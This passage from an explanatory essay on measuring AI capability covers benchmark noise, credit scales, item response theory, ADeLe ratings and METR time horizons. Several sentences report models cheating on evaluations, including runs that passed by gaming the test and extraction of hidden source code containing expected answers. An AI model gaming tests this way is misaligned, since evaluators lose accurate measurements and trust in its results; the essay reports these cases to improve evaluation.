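Continuous credit can also make results look more precise than they are. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix problems in real software, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. In September 2026, the top ten agents were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and adjacent agents were at most 1.4 points apart. Dong and colleagues calculated that the test can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. None of the 45 pairs among the top ten differed significantly, and the same was true on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line.

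The checks on the answers add a larger error. For the typical agent among the top 30, stricter checks rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had passed, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. After correction, the leading tier shrank from 23 agents to five. The correction also reversed the order of 8 out of 18 neighbouring pairs, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of close neighbours was mostly noise.

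Linear credit would give these ten agents slightly different scores, and a reader might take the differences seriously. Publishing tiers or margins of error would prevent that. A cutoff in the middle of the range would do more damage, because it would give some of the ten full credit and the others none.

### Equal gains in accuracy

Linear credit adds the same amount to a rating for a rise from 50% to 55% as for a rise from 90% to 95%, although the first removes a tenth of a system's mistakes and the second removes half. Which rise is the greater gain in ability depends on how one defines ability.

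The logarithm doesn't settle this for accuracy, because an evaluator can apply it either to the share of right answers or to the share of wrong ones. For GPT-5's 59.7% on MindCube, the results are:

| Scale | GPT-5's credit |
|---|---|
| Linear in accuracy | 0.44 |
| Logarithm of the share of right answers | 0.57 |
| Logarithm of the share of wrong answers | 0.21 |

All three scales give 0 for guessing and 1 for human performance, and rise with every gain in between. Yet GPT-5 is less than a quarter or more than half of the way to human level, depending on the scale. This is a serious objection to reading 0.44 as 44% of a human ability, and scales based on task difficulty are meant to address it directly. It is a weaker argument for cutoffs, which treat a rise from 50% to 55% and one from 50% to 89% as equal. The three scales also put any two systems in the same order on a given test, although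 they can differ on totals across several abilities.

### When partial accuracy is useless

A household robot that is right about where the stove is only 60% of the time would not be much use, yet GPT-5 gets almost half the credit for similar accuracy on MindCube. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do a job should set a minimum for that job. The right minimum varies because somebody who checks every answer can tolerate far more mistakes than somebody who relies on the system unsupervised. Publishing the accuracy lets each of them apply their own cutoff. Google accepts that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in one of its ten abilities affects performance in real work.

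Dong and colleagues handle the problem within each task by strictly checking whether a solution works and giving graded credit for quality only if it does. A fast solution that doesn't work gets 0. This answers the objection well for tasks that produce a quantity, but many don't. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a limit, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 20 to 30 tasks from three other tests.

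A pass can also hide differences in performance. Dong and colleagues ran four models three times each on 13 of those 18 tasks and recorded the quantities that the tests normally discard. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, every run by the three leading models passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro made it 1.3 times as fast. The quantities added less to the overall ranking, separating four of the six pairs of models instead of three. They also helped expose cheating, because two runs by another model that had passed by gaming the test stood out in the recorded figures.

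### The choice of comparison group

A percentile is meaningful only relative to a particular group. In the earlier example, people average 80% with a standard deviation of 5, so a system that scores 84% is at the 79th percentile. The same system would be at the 50th percentile of a better-educated group that averages 84%. Linear credit also depends on the group, but less strongly. With a chance level of 25%, raising the human reference from 80% to 84% lowers the credit for a system that scores 70% from 0.82 to 0.76.

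The comparison group can also change over time. When Dong and colleagues ranked models by their percentile among other AI models on each task, adding models to the group or removing them reversed the order of up to a third of pairs. A fixed sample of people, like the one Google proposes, would avoid this, though someone would still have to choose whom to include.

Dong and colleagues recommend fixing each task's baseline and reference and publishing them with a date. They also tried to put two sets of tasks on one scale. They split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half and treated these as old and new versions of the benchmark. Running only three agents on both halves linked them almost as accurately as re-running every old model.

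## Ability measured by the difficulty a system can handle

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used item response theory to put easy and hard tests on one scale. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that assign a difficulty to every question and an ability to every test-taker. A rating is then a position on the difficulty scale rather than the share of questions answered correctly. The Woodcock-Johnson's ability scale comes from such a model, and several research groups now rate AI systems in a similar way.

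### The gap between ability and difficulty

In a common version, the chance of success, P, depends on the gap between the ability, θ, and the difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The slope, k, sets how quickly the probability of success falls as questions get harder. When θ equals b, exp(0) is 1 and P is 1/2, so a system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

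Suppose a system has an ability of 3 and k is 1.5. On a question of difficulty 2, the gap is 1, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82. The table shows the system's chances on other questions, both with this slope and with a much steeper one.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% | 5% |
| k = 6 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

The curve approaches a step as its slope grows (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*). If real systems had curves this steep, "can do it" and "can't do it" would describe them almost perfectly.

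With the gentler slope, the same system scores 82% on a test of difficulty-2 questions and 18% on a test of difficulty-4 questions. An accuracy cutoff of 80% would give it full credit on the first test and none on the second, but its ability is 3 on both. An evaluator who switches to a harder test therefore needs only the difficulties of the new questions, not a new cutoff.

To estimate a system's ability, the evaluator looks for the θ that makes the system's answers most likely. Suppose the system gets questions of difficulty 1, 2 and 3 right and questions of difficulty 4 and 5 wrong. If k is 1.5 for every question, the best θ is about 3.5, because at that value the five chances of success add up to 3, the number of right answers.

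A system that got only the three hardest questions right would also be rated 3.5, because with equal slopes the estimate depends only on the number of right answers. But under the model, that pattern is about 8,000 times less likely than the first one, so an evaluator who checks how well the model fits will notice it. This check matters more for AI systems than for people, since AI systems fail easy questions more often.

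### Answers with several grades

In 1982, the psychometrician Geoff Masters extended the simplest of these models to questions with more than two possible marks. Each step up to a higher mark has its own difficulty, d. Mark 0 has a weight of 1, and the weight of mark x is:

weight = exp((θ − d₁) + (θ − d₂) + … + (θ − dₓ))

The chance of a given mark is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose a geometry proof earns 1 mark for the right approach, with a step difficulty of 1, and a second mark for completing it, with a step difficulty of 3. For a system with an ability of 2, the weights for 0, 1 and 2 marks are 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(1 − 1) = 1, which add up to 4.72. Its chance of exactly 1 mark is 2.72 / 4.72, or 58%.

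| Ability | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |

Each proof still earns a whole number of marks, but the average rises smoothly with ability. The step difficulties come from test-takers' results, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues decided themselves that transcribing clean audio should earn half the credit for speech recognition. The results can also show that few test-takers stop at a middle mark. If the two step difficulties were reversed, to 3 and then 1, a system with an ability of 2 would get exactly 1 mark only 16% of the time, because a system that found the approach could usually finish the proof.

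### Rating the questions with ADeLe

Evaluators usually estimate difficulties and abilities together from the answers of many test-takers. The difficulties then depend on who took the test, and for AI systems that group changes every few months. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating the questions themselves. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has four steps:

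1. A language model reads each question and rates its demands on 18 scales, following written descriptions and examples for each level. Level 0 means no demand, and the top level, 5+, has no upper limit.
2. The evaluator runs an AI system on the questions.
3. For each scale, the evaluator plots the system's success rate against the level of demand and fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve in the formula above.
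4. The system's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves (its volume). A question that asks for ten easy sums and counts as right only if all ten are right is harder than a single sum, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. It therefore gets a higher rating for volume and the same rating for quantitative reasoning. The all-tests rule makes a set of tests harder in the same way, and an evaluator could easily mistake the extra difficulty for a demand on ability.

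Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks by the level of each ability they require. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they don't find them very informative about AI. Those two abilities account for 20 of the 100 points in the AGI scheme.

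Suppose a system succeeds on 97% of the questions at level 1 of some scale, 88% at level 2, 61% at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 7% at level 5. A logistic curve with a slope of 1.5 fits these results and crosses 50% at level 3.3, so the system's ability on that scale is 3.3. The evaluator repeats this for the other scales to get a profile of 18 numbers, none of which depends on how other AI systems did.

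A profile can help explain individual failures. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales, in which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. This is an all-tests rule applied to one question, and it makes sense here because the system needs to meet every demand to answer the question.

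An average accuracy doesn't show how likely a system is to answer a particular question. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given system would answer correctly. It was more accurate than methods using fine-tuned language models or numerical summaries of the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty for AI. A table of points earned at cutoffs could hardly be used for such predictions.

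### Levels tied to the world population

A level of 3.3 means little to somebody who hasn't read the descriptions of the levels. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tie the levels to the share of the world's population, p, that would answer a question correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

With a base, B, of 10, level 1 is a question that one person in 10 would get right, level 2 one in 100, and level 5 one in 100,000. A question that 3% of people would get right is at level 1.5. With a base of 4, it would be at level 2.5. The researchers therefore estimate a base for each scale, so that a level means the same thing on all of them. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

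Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with published results from school tests, open reasoning tests and a British health study. They give a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test, then ask it to predict the rate for the whole world. The prediction has to account for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for what adults have forgotten since school.

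They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best version had low errors. But extrapolating from a school sample to the whole world is a much larger step, and they have no true figure to compare the result with. The highest levels are the least certain, because a sample would need hundreds of thousands of people to include more than a few who can answer a one-in-100,000 question.

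### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do them, averages the times of those who succeed, and then runs each AI model on every task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts success half the time. The curve is the same as before, with the logarithm of the human time, t, as the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon, h, as the ability:

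P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log h − log t)))

Because of the logarithms, raising the horizon from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same improvement as raising it from 10 hours to 20. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The best 50% horizon had already risen from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

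The November update added tasks that would take people much longer than the earlier ones. It also added work that requires judgment, which models do less well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like an ability rating in a profile, a time horizon applies to only one kind of work.

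### Moving the required success rate

The 50% in these definitions is also a cutoff, but a much gentler one than 80% accuracy on a test. Suppose an evaluator requires a success rate of s instead. Solving the formula for b gives the difficulty the system can handle at that rate:

difficulty reached = θ − ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

For a success rate of 80%, s / (1 − s) is 4 and its natural logarithm, ln, is 1.39. Raising the requirement from 50% to 80% therefore lowers the difficulty reached by 1.39 / k. For the system with an ability of 3.3 and a slope k of 1.5, the difficulty falls by 0.9, to level 2.4.

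The same shift appears in METR's results. Forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.8, which gives the other task lengths in the table.

| Required success | Difficulty lost | Level reached in the example | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.3 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
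| 60% | 0.41 / k | 3.0 | 83 minutes |
| 80% | 1.39 / k | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 / k | 1.8 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 / k | 0.2 | 29 seconds |

Raising the required success rate can lower a system's rating a lot in total, but each small increase lowers it only slightly. Going from 80% to 81% lowers the example system's level by 0.04 and shortens the tasks GPT-5 can handle from 25 minutes to 23. With all-or-nothing credit, raising the cutoff by one percentage point can remove all the points for an ability.

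The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The required success rate can still change rankings if systems have different slopes. Suppose a second system has an ability of 3.0 and a slope of 3. At a required rate of 50%, it is rated 3.0 and the first system 3.3, but at 80% it is rated 2.5 and the first system 2.4. The second system handles slightly easier work but is more reliable on it. The two are equal at a required rate of about 71%.

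AI models' slopes may not differ much. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Curves that gave every model the same slope predicted best. If all slopes are equal, switching from 50% to 80% divides every horizon by the same number, so the models' order can't change.

### Errors in the difficulties

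A difficulty scale is only as accurate as the difficulty values assigned to its tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and relied on an expert's estimate for each. These estimates are typically less accurate than measured times.

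Random errors in the recorded task times flatten the curve, because some tasks recorded as long are really short, and vice versa. That makes the 80% horizon too low. It also tends to make the 50% horizon too high for the strongest models, since the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from 0% to 60% remains possible.

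The trend is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long, but their doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

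Difficulty for people may also differ from difficulty for AI. GPT-5 should succeed on roughly half of attempts at tasks that take people around two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people doesn't by itself show which group it belongs to, so if GPT-5 fails at a two-hour task, the user can't assume that trying again will help.

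### Flat stretches and odd curves

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase in time.

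In a flat stretch like this, a time horizon behaves rather like a rating near a cutoff. If a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task are almost equally hard, a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon from one to the other. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch, horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original margins of error. Difficulty may also rise unevenly over the longer tasks METR has since added.

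One remedy is to report θ itself instead of converting it to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of θ, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published trend. But θ has no natural unit, so readers can't easily compare it with human work.

A fitted curve can also lower a model's rating when its results improve, which a cutoff on accuracy cannot do. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit the occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more successes on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, so an evaluator who published both figures would at least have a warning that something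 was odd.

Some failures have little to do with ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied tendencies such as risk aversion. A system can fail by having too much or too little of such a tendency. A reckless system and an overcautious one may both do badly on a task well within their ability, and fitting a curve in which success only falls with difficulty would underestimate the ability of both. The researchers predicted success better from abilities and tendencies together than from either alone.

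### Beyond the hardest questions

An evaluator can't locate the point of 50% success if the system succeeds on nearly everything. A question adds the most information about ability when the chance of success is close to 50%, and for questions with the same slope the standard error is:

standard error of θ = 1 / √(sum of k² × P × (1 − P) over all questions)

With 100 questions at the system's own level and a slope of 1.5, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.13 levels. If all the questions are three levels below the system's own, the standard error rises to 0.64 levels. If the system gets every question right, the best-fitting ability is infinite.

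METR ran into this problem in 2026. Its suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks caused almost all of the difference.

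How the evaluator scores a few doubtful runs also matters a great deal near the top of a suite. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The longer tasks in the November update raise the suite's limit, but a better model will eventually reach the new one.

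### Rounding to whole levels

Rounding the ability to a whole number gives a simpler label but brings back the jumps. A system at 3.49 gets level 3 and one at 3.51 gets level 4. On the 100-question test with a standard error of 0.13, a system with a true ability of 3.5 would get each level about half the time, just like a system whose accuracy equals the cutoff. Rounding down would move the jumps to whole numbers, affecting systems near 3 and 4.

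Awarding 2 points for reaching level 4 would have the same effect, even if the underlying estimate had several decimal places. Rounding to one decimal place does little harm, because a step of 0.1 is smaller than the standard error of even this fairly precise test.
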